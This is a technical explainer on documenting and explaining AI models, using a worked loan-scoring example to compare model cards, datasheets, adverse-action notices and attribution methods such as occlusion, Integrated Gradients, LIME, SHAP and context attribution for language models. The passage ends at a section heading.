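# Explaining training data, inputs and decisions in AI documentation: attribution methods and their faithfulness

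## What is there to explain about an AI model?

A machine learning model is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as a loan application or a photograph, into an output, such as a credit score or a label. Developers choose the function's general form, and a training procedure sets the numbers inside it so that its outputs fit a large collection of examples. The finished model may predict well even though nobody, including its developers, can tell from those numbers why it gave one output rather than another. Partly for that reason, developers publish documents about their models. In some fields, such as lending, the law also requires organisations to give reasons to the people they turn down.

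In AI documentation, "explanation" can refer to three things: the data the model learned from, the parts of a particular input that affected its output, and the decision someone made using that output. They are easy to confuse because each seems to answer "why did this happen?" They are easier to distinguish in a simple case, such as a bank's lending model.

### One loan application

Suppose a bank trains a model on 40,000 of its past loans, along with a record of which borrowers repaid. The model works from three facts about an applicant: yearly income in thousands of dollars (x₁), debt payments as a percentage of income (x₂), and the number of times lenders have recently looked up the applicant's credit file (x₃). Training arrives at this formula for the score:

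f(x) = 600 + x₁ − 2x₂ − 10x₃

Real lending models can have far more inputs and no formula this simple, but this one is easier to follow. An applicant, Dana, earns 40,000 dollars, spends 45% of it on debt and has three recent inquiries on her file. Her score is 600 + 40 − 90 − 30 = 520. The bank lends at 540 and above, so it turns her down.

If Dana asks what data the model learned from, the bank can truthfully answer "40,000 past loans". This doesn't help her, because the bank could give the same answer to every applicant, including the ones it approved.

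To work out which parts of her application moved the score, the bank needs something to compare her with. One choice is the average applicant, who scores, say, 580.

| Feature | Dana | Average applicant | Points per unit | Contribution to Dana's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (thousands of dollars) | 40 | 50 | +1 | −10 |
| Debt payments (% of income) | 45 | 30 | −2 | −30 |
| Recent inquiries | 3 | 1 | −10 | −20 |

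The contributions add up to the 60-point difference between Dana's score and the average applicant's, and debt accounts for half of it. But the table doesn't show why an inquiry lowers the score by ten points. Borrowers with many inquiries may have defaulted more often across all 40,000 loans, or a few hundred bad loans from one broker in one bad year may have increased the penalty. The table also doesn't determine the decision, which depends on the bank's cut-off. If the cut-off had been 510, Dana would have got past the model with the same score and the same three contributions.

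Now suppose the cut-off is 510. Dana passes, her file goes to a loan officer, and the officer turns her down because he cannot confirm that she has the job she listed. Every number in the table is still correct, but none of them is the reason for the refusal. Under the official commentary in *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, from the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a lender that refuses someone at the human stage must give reasons from that stage, even if the score also used the same factors. So Dana's letter would read "unable to verify employment". That would be true, but it would not tell her that her debt payments lowered her score by 30 points and could lead a stricter bank to refuse her next application.

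Which answer matters depends on who is asking. In *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) contrast a loan applicant, who wants to know what to change, with a hospital deciding whether an early warning system for cardiac arrest is ready for its wards. The applicant needs a short list of changes that would each alter the outcome. The paper suggests that a scientist studying a model of protein interactions might accept some false leads in order to miss fewer real ones.

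### Describing data and attributing an output to it

An explanation can cover the bank's past loans in two ways. In a data description, the bank reports where the loans came from, how many there are and who the borrowers were. Training data attribution gives each loan a score that estimates how Dana's result would change if the bank removed or reweighted that loan and retrained the model.

A good description can be useless as an attribution. Bacha and George (2025) solve a small case exactly in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*. The rule to learn is y = x₁ + x₂. Every training example but one has x₂ = 0, so only the remaining example, at (0, c), carries any information about the effect of x₂. They fit a ridge regression, a linear model with a penalty λ that keeps its weights small. Its prediction at a new point (0, t) is tc²/(c² + λ), which comes entirely from that one example.

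With 1,000 training examples, c = 2, λ = 1 and t = 3, the prediction is 3 × 4/5 = 2.4. Deleting any one of the 999 uninformative examples and retraining leaves the prediction at 2.4, but deleting the example at (0, 2) and retraining reduces it to 0. A developer could accurately document the number of examples and their source, and a reader would still not know that this prediction depended on one of them. The case is deliberately extreme, but a reader can't tell from a count or a list of sources how far a real model is from it.

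Feature attribution, which scores each part of an input by how much it contributed to one output, has a blind spot of its own. Bacha and George's example is a photograph of a zebra in which the method highlights the stripes. The highlighting does not show whether the model learned about stripes from pictures of zebras or from something else in the training set. A list of the most influential training pictures has the opposite gap, since it does not show which region of each picture mattered. (Their own method tries to join the two, by tracing a prediction to regions of training images.)

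*Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) argues that the methods for scoring inputs, training examples and a model's internal components mostly rely on the same techniques: changing something and watching the output, taking gradients, and fitting a simple linear approximation. The paper makes a good case that the techniques are shared, but that doesn't mean one kind of answer can replace another. For example, Dana's inquiries lowered her score by 20 points relative to the average applicant, regardless of which training loans were responsible for the ten-point deduction.

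### Four kinds of document

A *datasheet* documents a dataset. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) borrows the idea from electronics, where every component comes with a sheet of its operating characteristics and test results. Its questions fall into seven groups: motivation, composition, collection process, preprocessing and labelling, uses, distribution, and maintenance. The dataset's creators state, for instance, how many items it holds, whether it is a sample of something larger, and whether the people in it consented. This is data description that readers have to take on trust, as Gebru and colleagues note that a datasheet is not meant as proof of what a dataset contains.

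A *model card* is a short document, of one or two pages in the original proposal, on a trained model's purpose, data, performance and limits. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, which they presented at a conference in January 2019, proposed nine sections. Bhat, Coursey and colleagues (2023), in *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation*, give a plain summary of each, and the bank might fill them in like this:

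| Section | What the bank might write |
|---|---|
| Model Details | Developer, version, date, type of model, licence, contact address |
| Intended Use | Scoring personal loans; not for mortgages or business loans |
| Factors | Groups and conditions that may affect accuracy, such as age or a short credit history |
| Metrics | How often the model rejects good borrowers and accepts bad ones; the cut-off of 540 |
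| Evaluation Data | The loans on which the bank tested the model, and why it chose them |
| Training Data | The 40,000 past loans, or at least their distribution across groups |
| Quantitative Analyses | Error rates for each group, and for combinations such as young women |
| Ethical Considerations | Sensitive data, possible harms, steps to reduce them |
| Caveats and Recommendations | Anything left over, such as the absence of applicants whom the bank refused |

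None of the nine sections requires the bank to explain why the model gives a particular output. Mitchell and colleagues mention methods for doing so, including saliency maps (pictures that highlight the pixels an output depends on), but only as additional details that a developer may include. They also list people affected by a model among the card's readers, and hope that such people could use it to pursue remedies. Dana could learn a good deal from a full card, for example that the model wrongly rejects young applicants more often than older ones. But unless the bank printed the formula, she could not find out how much her inquiries counted against her. *Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) lists explainability among the subjects that developers overlook.

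A *system card* is a longer report on a model's training, tests and safety, usually published by the developer when the model is released. The term can also mean a report on the whole product around a model. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) credits Meta with formalising this wider version, on the argument that risk arises where data, model and product meet, not in the model alone. For the bank, such a card would cover the cut-off and the loan officer as well as the formula. It would describe more of how decisions are made, but still not explain any single decision. *Knowledge Cards* (2026) similarly objects that model cards, data cards and system cards describe a system and its data but not the system's reasoning about a particular concept.

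Unlike the others, the *individual notice* goes to one person about one decision. Under the US rules, a lender that refuses credit must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant of her right to ask for them, and "you did not reach our qualifying score" is not specific enough. The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against her, so "length of residence" is enough. One sample letter in the CFPB's *Appendix C to Part 1002* has a sentence on the data behind the score, which mentions "analyses of repayment histories of large numbers of customers", and then lists four reasons, including the number of recent inquiries. Dana would get a very sparse description of the data and a list of factors without points, with nothing to link the two.

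Crosman (2026), in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*, reports that from 1 January banks in Colorado must disclose their use of AI in decisions that affect customers and show them all the data it used to deny a loan. "Data" here seems to mean the applicant's own record, since customers also get a way to correct mistakes in it. This differs from the training data on a model card, and readers could easily confuse the two.

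### Terms and notation

Dana's income is a *feature*, meaning one item of the input. The numbers 600, 1, −2 and −10 are *parameters*, the values that training sets. To set them, the procedure needs a *loss*, which measures how far the model's output is from the right answer on a given example, and it looks for the parameters that make the average loss as small as possible:

θ̂ = the θ that minimises (1/n) × [L(z₁, θ) + … + L(zₙ, θ)]

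A *gradient* lists the rates at which a quantity changes as each of the numbers it depends on changes slightly. Attribution methods use two kinds. The first is the gradient of the output with respect to the input, ∇ₓf. For the lending model it is (1, −2, −10), where the −10 means that each additional inquiry takes off ten points. The second is the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters, ∇θL, which is used to train many models. For example, a model with a single parameter, f(x) = θx, might be trained on one example with x = 2 and y = 6, using the squared error as the loss. At θ = 2 the model outputs 4, the loss is (4 − 6)² = 4, and the gradient is 2 × 2 × (4 − 6) = −8. The minus sign means that raising θ lowers the loss, so training raises θ in small steps until it reaches 3, where the loss is zero.

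| Symbol | Meaning | In the lending example |
|---|---|---|
| f, or f with parameters θ | the model | the scoring formula |
| x = (x₁, …, x_d) | an input with d features | (40, 45, 3) for Dana |
| x′ | the baseline, a reference input for comparison | (50, 30, 1) |
| θ | the parameters | (600, 1, −2, −10) |
| z = (x, y) | a training example: an input and its correct answer | a past loan and whether the borrower repaid |
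| L(z, θ) | the loss on example z | the error on one past loan |
| φ(x) = (φ₁, …, φ_d) | the attribution vector, with one score per feature | (−10, −30, −20) |
| ψⱼ(x) | the attribution score of training example zⱼ | the effect of past loan j on Dana's score |

A *local* explanation concerns the model's output for one input. φ(x) is local because it explains only the output for Dana. A *global* explanation concerns the model as a whole, and an example is that each inquiry subtracts ten points. The two can look quite different. Another applicant with one inquiry, the average number, would get a contribution of zero from inquiries, even though that feature matters a great deal to the model overall.

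Some explanations are built into the model. Anyone can read the bank's formula and repeat the sum. Nobody can do this for a neural network with millions of parameters, so somebody has to add an explanation afterwards with a separate method, which researchers call *post hoc*. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that the claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" needs checking like any other. Their example is attention, a mechanism in language models that assigns weights to the words of a text. Researchers had treated these weights as an explanation of the output, until later work cast doubt on whether they reflected how the model reached it.

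### Faithful and plausible

An explanation is *faithful* to the extent that it accurately represents what the model does, and *plausible* to the extent that it convinces people, whether or not it is accurate. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend and an explanation that the judge takes for the model's actual reasoning. They write that the worst case may be an explanation that is convincing but wrong.

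## How do attribution methods score the inputs to a prediction?

Each of Dana's three contributions is the difference between her value and the average applicant's, multiplied by the feature's weight in the formula. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) derives the same rule for any linear model with independent features. Most methods would give Dana these numbers if they compared her with the same average applicant, because each feature in a linear formula adds its points regardless of the other features' values.

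In a neural network, the effect of one input usually depends on the others, so an attribution method needs a rule for crediting inputs with an effect that they only have together. For example, f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ × x₂ equals 6 at (2, 3), and the rule determines how much of the 6 is credited to x₁ and how much to x₂. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) uses the same function to show that attributions can differ without any of them being wrong.

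### Removing one feature at a time

*Occlusion* replaces one feature with its baseline value, runs the model again and records the drop in the output:

φᵢ = f(x) − f(x with xᵢ replaced by x′ᵢ)

With a baseline of (0, 0), removing x₁ reduces the output from 2 × 3 = 6 to 0 × 3 = 0, and removing x₂ reduces it to 2 × 0 = 0. Each feature therefore scores 6, and the scores add up to twice the output. The sum can exceed the output because each score is the drop from setting that feature alone to zero, not a share of the output. Setting either factor to zero makes the whole product zero, so both scores equal the full output.

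By contrast, occlusion scores features too low when they duplicate each other. For example, the function max(x₁, x₂) returns the larger of its two inputs. At (1, 1), setting either input to zero leaves the output at 1, so both features score 0, even though setting both to zero would reduce the output to 0. A score of zero can therefore mean either that a feature has no effect on the output or that another feature duplicates it.

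In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), Zeiler and Fergus moved a grey square over photographs and watched the classifier's output to see whether the network was finding the object or only using its surroundings. The size of the square matters, probably because a small one hides pixels whose neighbours carry much the same information. *Grad-CAM* (2016) tested squares from 10 to 90 pixels wide and settled on 35 as a good compromise between a sharp map and a smooth one.

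### Following the slope

Occlusion needs a separate model call for each feature, which for a photograph of 100 by 100 pixels means 10,000 calls. The gradient gives the slope for every feature in a single backward pass through the network. *Gradient times input* multiplies each slope by the feature's value:

φᵢ = xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ

Gradient times input multiplies each input by the slope of the output with respect to that input. In the product x₁x₂, with x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 3, the slope with respect to x₁ is 3, so x₁ scores 2 × 3 = 6. The slope with respect to x₂ is 2, so x₂ scores 3 × 2 = 6. These scores match the occlusion scores because the product is linear in each factor, so the slope stays the same as that factor is reduced to zero. When the slope changes along the way, the two methods can give different scores.

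Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a case where that assumption fails. The function is f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU is a common component of neural networks that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2, occlusion gives the function's only feature a score of 1, but gradient times input gives it a score of 0 because the slope there is zero.

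Gradient times input also has an implicit baseline of zero, and what zero represents depends on the units. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) argues that a temperature should get the same score in Celsius and in Fahrenheit. Suppose a model's output rises by 2 points per degree Celsius. At 20 °C, gradient times input gives a score of 40. In Fahrenheit, the same temperature is 68 °F and the output rises by about 1.11 points per degree, so the score is about 76.

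*Integrated Gradients*, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues propose, deals with both problems. It measures the slope at many points along the straight line from a stated baseline to the input, averages those slopes, and multiplies the average by the distance the feature has travelled:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here α is the fraction of the path completed. For the product with baseline (0, 0), the point at fraction α is (2α, 3α). The slope with respect to x₁ is 3α, which averages 1.5 over the path, so x₁ scores 2 × 1.5 = 3. The slope with respect to x₂ is 2α, which averages 1, so x₂ scores 3 × 1 = 3. The two scores add up to 6, the total change in the output. In the ReLU example, the slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the score is 2 × ½ = 1, which also equals the change in the output.

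In practice, a computer replaces the integral with a sum over m evenly spaced points. For the product, this gives each feature 3(m + 1)/m. One point gives 6, the same as gradient times input. Twenty points give 3.15, and 300 give 3.01. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the total to within 5% of the true difference, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation system. They recommend comparing the total with f(x) − f(x′) and adding points if the two don't match. This check takes little computation, and anyone who publishes such scores could report the result in one line.

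### Fitting a simple model around the input

A method that uses gradients needs access to the inside of a network, and it can't handle models that have no useful slope, such as decision trees. LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, only needs to send inputs and read outputs. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe the procedure:

1. Divide the input into parts that a person can understand, such as the words of a text or patches of similar pixels in a photograph.
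2. Make many altered copies, each with a random selection of parts switched off, by deleting words or greying out patches.
3. Get the model's output for each copy.
4. Give each copy a weight that shrinks with its distance D from the original, π = exp(−D²/σ²).
5. Fit a linear model g to the outputs by making the weighted sum of π × (f − g)² as small as possible, with a limit on how many parts it may use. Its coefficients are the scores.

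The product of two numbers has four copies: one with both features on (output 6), two with one feature off (output 0) and one with both off (output 0). No linear formula fits all four, so the scores depend on how much weight each copy gets. Suppose that each switched-off feature multiplies a copy's weight by w. The best fit then gives each feature a score of 6/(1 + w). The scores are 3 and 3 if all the copies count equally (w = 1), 4 and 4 if w = ½, and approach 6 and 6 as w approaches zero. A user of LIME can therefore get either of the earlier answers, or anything in between, by changing σ.

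The fitted formula is also only approximate at the input itself. With w = ½, it has a constant of −2.67 and predicts 5.33 at (2, 3), where the model's output is 6. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring how well the formula matches the model and showing users the result. They also concede that a list of patches cannot explain some behaviour, such as a model labelling sepia photographs "retro".

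LIME can still expose a bad model. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a classifier that distinguished posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy. The explanation for one post's classification listed the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. The word "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

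### Sharing out the difference

In 1953 the game theorist Lloyd Shapley worked out a way to divide the proceeds of a joint effort among its participants. When his method is applied to a model, the participants are the features. The calculation starts from the baseline and switches features to their real values one at a time, repeating this for every possible order. A feature's *Shapley value* is the change in the output when that feature is switched, averaged over all the orders.

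| Order | Change when x₁ arrives | Change when x₂ arrives |
|---|---|---|
| x₁, then x₂ | f(2, 0) − f(0, 0) = 0 | f(2, 3) − f(2, 0) = 6 |
| x₂, then x₁ | f(2, 3) − f(0, 3) = 6 | f(0, 3) − f(0, 0) = 0 |
| Average | 3 | 3 |

With d features, it is shorter to group the orders by which features have already arrived:

φᵢ = the sum, over every set S of features other than i, of [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

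The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before feature i. The *value function* v(S) defines the output when only the features in S are known. In the table, v fills in the unknown features from one fixed baseline, a version that Sundararajan and Najmi call Baseline Shapley. Other versions average over the values in a dataset, and their results can change if the features are correlated.

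Exact Shapley values require computing v for all 2ᵈ subsets of the d features. Dana's three features have 8 subsets. Twenty features have more than a million, and Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit at about that number of features. Most published "SHAP values" therefore come from one of several shortcuts.

*Kernel SHAP* is the general-purpose one. Lundberg and Lee noticed that LIME's regression returns exact Shapley values if it drops the limit on features and uses a particular set of weights. A copy with k of the d features switched on gets the weight

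(d − 1) / [ C(d, k) × k × (d − k) ]

where C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k features from d. With four features, a copy that keeps one or three of them has a weight of 1/4, and a copy that keeps two has a weight of 1/8. The copies that keep none or all have infinite weight, which forces the fit to be exact at the baseline and at the input. For the product, this fixes the constant at 0 and the sum of the scores at 6, and the best remaining fit is 3 and 3. In real use the program draws a sample of the copies, so the result is an estimate.

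TreeSHAP uses the structure of decision trees to compute exact SHAP values quickly. Its running time grows with T × L × D², for T trees with L leaves and depth D. A model of 100 trees with 32 leaves and a depth of 5 takes on the order of 80,000 steps, however many features it has. Deep SHAP approximates SHAP values for a neural network by combining the values for its components. GradientSHAP averages Integrated Gradients over many baselines from the data.

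### The choice of baseline

If the baseline moves from (0, 0) to (1, 1), where the product is 1, the difference to explain falls from 6 to 5. Changing x₁ from its baseline value first adds f(2, 1) − f(1, 1) = 1, and changing it second adds f(2, 3) − f(1, 3) = 3, so its Shapley value is the average, 2. For x₂ the changes are 4 and 2, so its value is 3.

| Method | Baseline (0, 0) | Sum | Baseline (1, 1) | Sum |
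|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 6 and 6 | 12 | 3 and 4 | 7 |
| Gradient times (input − baseline) | 6 and 6 | 12 | 3 and 4 | 7 |
| Integrated Gradients | 3 and 3 | 6 | 2 and 3 | 5 |
| Shapley values | 3 and 3 | 6 | 2 and 3 | 5 |
| Difference to explain | | 6 | | 5 |

Under occlusion, scores of "6 and 6" mean that the output would fall by 6 if either input alone became zero. "3 and 3" means that the two inputs share equally in the rise from 0 to 6, because the output stays at 0 if either input is 0. "2 and 3" divides the smaller rise from 1 to 6, and x₂ gets more of it because it has moved further from its baseline. All three pairs correctly describe the same function at the same input values, so a reader needs to know the method and the baseline to interpret them.

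Suppose the bank instead compared Dana with an applicant who just passes at 540, with an income of 50,000 dollars, debt payments of 40% and three inquiries. Dana scores 20 points lower than this applicant, 10 because of income and 10 because of debt. Her inquiries contribute nothing, although they accounted for a 20-point loss in the comparison with the average applicant. The bank's explanation would therefore no longer include her inquiries, even though the formula and her file are unchanged.

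Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that contains no signal and gives an output near zero, such as a black image or, for text, a vector of zeros in place of each word. They warn that a near-zero score isn't enough. Someone could imperceptibly alter a photograph of a microscope so that the network scores it at zero for "elephant", and if that photograph were the baseline, the attributions would reflect the alterations. A black baseline has another problem when the photograph shows a black cat. The cat's pixels equal the baseline, so xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero and Integrated Gradients can't credit them, however much the network relies on them. Blurred copies, average images and random draws from the training data avoid this problem, but each changes what the input is compared with. A loan application has no obvious blank version, since an income of zero is a fact about the applicant, not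 missing information.

### What the axioms guarantee

Sundararajan and colleagues looked for an experiment to identify the best attribution method, but concluded that they could not separate a method's faults from the model's own odd behaviour. So they turned to *axioms*, properties that any sensible method should have and that a mathematician can prove or disprove. The Shapley column here assumes a fixed baseline.

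| Axiom | Requirement | Occlusion | Gradient times input | Integrated Gradients | Shapley | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The scores add up to f(x) − f(x′) | No | Only for linear models | Yes | Yes | No |
| Sensitivity | If input and baseline differ in one feature and the outputs differ, that feature's score is not zero | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Not always |
| Implementation invariance | Two models with identical outputs for every input get identical scores | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
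| Symmetry | Interchangeable features with equal values, in both input and baseline, get equal scores | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Apart from sampling error |
| Dummy | A feature that the function does not depend on scores zero | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Apart from sampling error |

Sources disagree about whether LIME satisfies the sensitivity axiom. Sarpong and Commey say it does, but Sundararajan and colleagues object that LIME's altered copies of the input might all fall on a flat part of the function. The answer depends on how far the copies are from the input.

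Implementation invariance may look too obvious to need stating, but some well-known methods violate it. *Layer-wise relevance propagation* starts with the output score and passes it back through the network layer by layer, dividing it at each neuron according to a fixed rule, until all of it has reached the inputs. *DeepLIFT* does the same with the difference between the output and a reference output. Both depend on how the network is wired. Sundararajan and colleagues give two networks that always agree:

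A = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

B = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

Networks A and B both output 1 at (3, 1). With a reference of (0, 0), DeepLIFT's usual rule gives x₁ and x₂ scores of 1.5 and −0.5 in network A, but 2 and −1 in network B. Integrated Gradients gives 1.5 and −0.5 in both. With DeepLIFT, a developer could therefore rewrite a network without changing its outputs and get a different explanation. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) also lists DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation as failing this axiom. Sarpong and Commey mark both methods as satisfying it under certain conditions, but the two networks rule out a general guarantee.

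(Grad-CAM, a popular method for image networks, passes back the gradient of one class's score, and only as far as the last convolutional layer, where the network still keeps track of position. The result is a coarse map of regions, so completeness for individual pixels doesn't arise.)

The five axioms rule out some methods but leave more than one. Integrated Gradients and Baseline Shapley satisfy all five and gave the same answers for the product, but they don't always agree. Sundararajan and colleagues compare them on the smaller of two numbers, min(x₁, x₂), at (1, 3) with a baseline of (0, 0). Along the straight line from the baseline to the input, x₁ is always the smaller, so Integrated Gradients gives it all the credit, 1 and 0. Baseline Shapley treats the two inputs as equally necessary and gives each ½. In the paper's words, preferring one result over the other "seems somewhat subjective".

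Lundberg and Lee prove that only one set of scores satisfies their three axioms, the result people usually cite in favour of SHAP. But the proof takes the value function as given. Sundararajan and Najmi identify several value functions in the literature, each with its own "unique" Shapley values, and conclude that the differences make the uniqueness result meaningless. That seems right as a criticism of how people use the theorem, though the theorem still holds once someone specifies the value function.

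### Five choices behind a score

Sarpong and Commey trace the disagreements to five choices. In most methods, only some of these choices are explicit, and the software's default settings determine the rest.

| Choice | Question | Where it matters most | For x₁ × x₂ at (2, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value function | What does the output count as when only some features are known? | Shapley values, SHAP | With only x₁ known: 0 if x₂ comes from (0, 0), 2 if it comes from (1, 1) |
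| Reference (the baseline) | Compared with what? | Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT | From (0, 0): 3 and 3. From (1, 1): 2 and 3. From (2, 0): 0 and 6 |
| Path | By what route from baseline to input? | Integrated Gradients | Straight line: 3 and 3. Along x₁ and then x₂: 0 and 6 |
| Perturbation distribution | Which altered inputs count as nearby? | LIME, occlusion | All copies equal: 3 and 3. Half weight per removal: 4 and 4 |
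| Conservation rule | What quantity passes back through the network? | Layer-wise relevance propagation, DeepLIFT | Depends on how the network computes the product |

The path row also shows how Shapley values relate to Integrated Gradients. Moving from (0, 0) to (2, 3) along x₁ first and then x₂ gives x₁ a score of 0 and x₂ a score of 6. Moving along x₂ first reverses the scores. Shapley values average the scores from these two routes, while Integrated Gradients follows the straight line between the two points.

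Sarpong and Commey conclude that a disagreement between two methods about a prediction is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods make the same choices. For example, if two heat maps differ because one uses a black baseline and the other a grey one, the difference is not evidence that the model is uncertain.

The list leaves out the choice of which number to explain, because Sarpong and Commey fix it in advance as the score for a particular class before it is converted into a probability. This choice can matter as much as the others. If the target is the logarithm of the product, then ln(x₁ × x₂) = ln x₁ + ln x₂, and the interaction disappears. With a baseline of (1, 1), occlusion, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values now all give 0.69 and 1.10.

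### Attributing a language model's answer

A language model takes in text and produces text, so it isn't obvious what to treat as the features or which number to explain. The features could be *tokens*, the words and pieces of words that the model processes. If the model is answering from documents retrieved by a search, sentences or whole passages are more useful.

For the target, the usual approach is to hold the model's answer R fixed and ask how probable that exact answer was, given the context C and the question Q. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it. A 20-token answer in which every token had a probability of 0.8 has a probability of only about 0.01, so researchers work with the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum:

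log p(R | C, Q) = log p(r₁ | C, Q) + log p(r₂ | C, Q, r₁) + …

If deleting a sentence from the input lowers the probability of the answer from 0.9 to 0.3, the log-probability falls by ln 3, or about 1.10. This drop measures how much the sentence supported the exact wording of the answer. It does not show what the model would have written without the sentence, which might be the same fact in other words.

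Scoring the inputs to a large model also takes far more computation. A lending model can score thousands of altered applications in a moment, but each altered context requires another run of the large model. Leaving out each sentence of a 98-sentence document in turn takes 98 extra runs. Computing exact Shapley values would take 2⁹⁸ runs, roughly 3 followed by 29 zeros. Integrated Gradients needs far fewer passes, but it requires access to the model's internals, which customers of a commercial service usually don't have.

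Most of the recent work on this problem starts from *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the term *context attribution* for finding the parts of a context that led a model to generate a statement. *ContextCite* distinguishes this from the citations that many chatbots produce, which point to text that supports a statement. Suppose that a bank's assistant misreads a sentence in the lending policy and gives a wrong answer. Context attribution should find the misread sentence, while a search for support finds nothing because no sentence supports the answer.

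The procedure is close to LIME's:

1. Split the context into sentences.
2. Make random versions of the context in which each sentence has an even chance of staying in.
3. For each version, calculate the probability p of the original answer and convert it to ln(p/(1 − p)), which has no upper or lower limit and so suits a linear fit better.
4. Fit a linear model with *lasso*, a form of regression that sets most coefficients to exactly zero. The coefficients that remain are the scores.

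In one of their examples, about the weather in Antarctica, 32 runs were enough for a context of 98 sentences. That is normally too few measurements to estimate 98 unknowns, but it works here because only a few sentences matter to any one statement, and lasso favors solutions with few nonzero weights. Two sentences accounted for most of the Antarctica answer, and the effect of removing both was about the sum of their separate effects. Where sentences interact strongly, as in the product of two numbers, a linear fit splits or blurs the joint effect.

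Random removal also handles repeated facts better than removing one sentence at a time. If two sentences state the same fact, deleting only one changes little, so both get scores near zero, like the two features in the max example. Both sentences are missing from a quarter of ContextCite's random versions, so the fitted scores can reflect that they matter. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also suggest using the scores to find instructions that an attacker has hidden in a retrieved web page, since text that hijacks an answer should score highly.

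Later methods mostly try to reduce computation or give finer detail. *AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) returns to leaving out one piece at a time, but with less computation. It uses a smaller model as a stand-in, scores large blocks of text before the pieces inside them, and discards unpromising pieces early. The smaller the stand-in, the less closely its scores match those of the model being explained. Because the method still estimates the effect of removing a single piece, it handles duplicated facts poorly.

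ContextCite needs a fresh set of runs to fit a new linear model for every answer. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) proposes AT2, a method that instead learns to compute the scores from the language model's attention weights. *TokenShapley* (Xiao and colleagues, 2025) scores individual tokens, which helps when a single number or name in an answer is in doubt. It calculates exact Shapley values without random sampling, but for a nearest-neighbour model, which predicts from the most similar stored examples. Whether the scores also hold for the language model depends on how well the nearest-neighbour model imitates it.

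In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) compare ContextCite, AttriBoT and TokenShapley with a fourth method, TracLLM, which searches long contexts for the passages worth testing. They point out that all four can give a low score to a passage that contains the answer, because the model may have learned the answer during training and would give it without the passage. In their example, the passage correctly explains that a certain command works in version 1 of pandas, a programming library.

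Trinh and colleagues call such scores unfaithful. But the low score is correct by Cohen-Wang and colleagues' definition, because removing the passage doesn't change the answer. Cohen-Wang and colleagues use "contribute" to mean the effect of the text, while Trinh and colleagues want credit for the knowledge in it. Deleting a sentence from the context doesn't delete the same fact from the model's parameters, so the model's memory acts as one more duplicate. If the bank's assistant discarded low-scoring passages to keep its answers short, it could lose the paragraph a loan officer needs to check the answer.

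## Do input scores describe the model or the data?

To calculate a Shapley value, a program has to fill in the features it treats as unknown, and how it does this matters when features are correlated. Dana's debt payments and inquiries probably are, because people who borrow a lot also apply for credit a lot. Suppose the program is given the 45% of her income that Dana spends on debt, but treats her income and inquiries as unknown. It could average over all applicants, who average $50,000 in income and one inquiry. Or it could average over only the applicants who also spend 45% on debt, and they might have the same average income but average two inquiries.

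The expected score is 600 + 50 − 90 − 10 = 550 under the first rule and 540 under the second. The average score is 580, so learning about her debt lowers the expected score by 30 points under the first rule and 40 under the second. The extra ten points come from the inquiries that people with heavy debts tend to have, not from the debt term in the formula.

The first rule is the *interventional* value function and the second is the *conditional* one. (Some papers call them marginal and observational.) If S is the set of known features, R is the rest, and E means the average, then:

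Interventional: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_R)], with X_R drawn from everyone

Conditional: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_R) | X_S = x_S], with X_R drawn only from people who match x on the features in S

If the features are independent, people who match Dana on one feature have the same distribution of the other features as everyone else. Both rules average over the same values, so they give identical Shapley values. If the features are dependent, the rules may still agree for a particular model, but they can't agree for every model. If a model outputs 1 when the features in R fall within some range and 0 otherwise, the interventional value is the share of all people in that range, and the conditional value is the share among people who match x. If those shares were equal for every range and every x, the features would be independent by definition.

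Readers can't tell from the label "SHAP value" which rule a developer used. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional rule, but Kernel SHAP uses the interventional one because it is easier to compute. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) classifies the original TreeSHAP as conditional, but TreeSHAP's developers later changed the method.

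### A feature the model never reads

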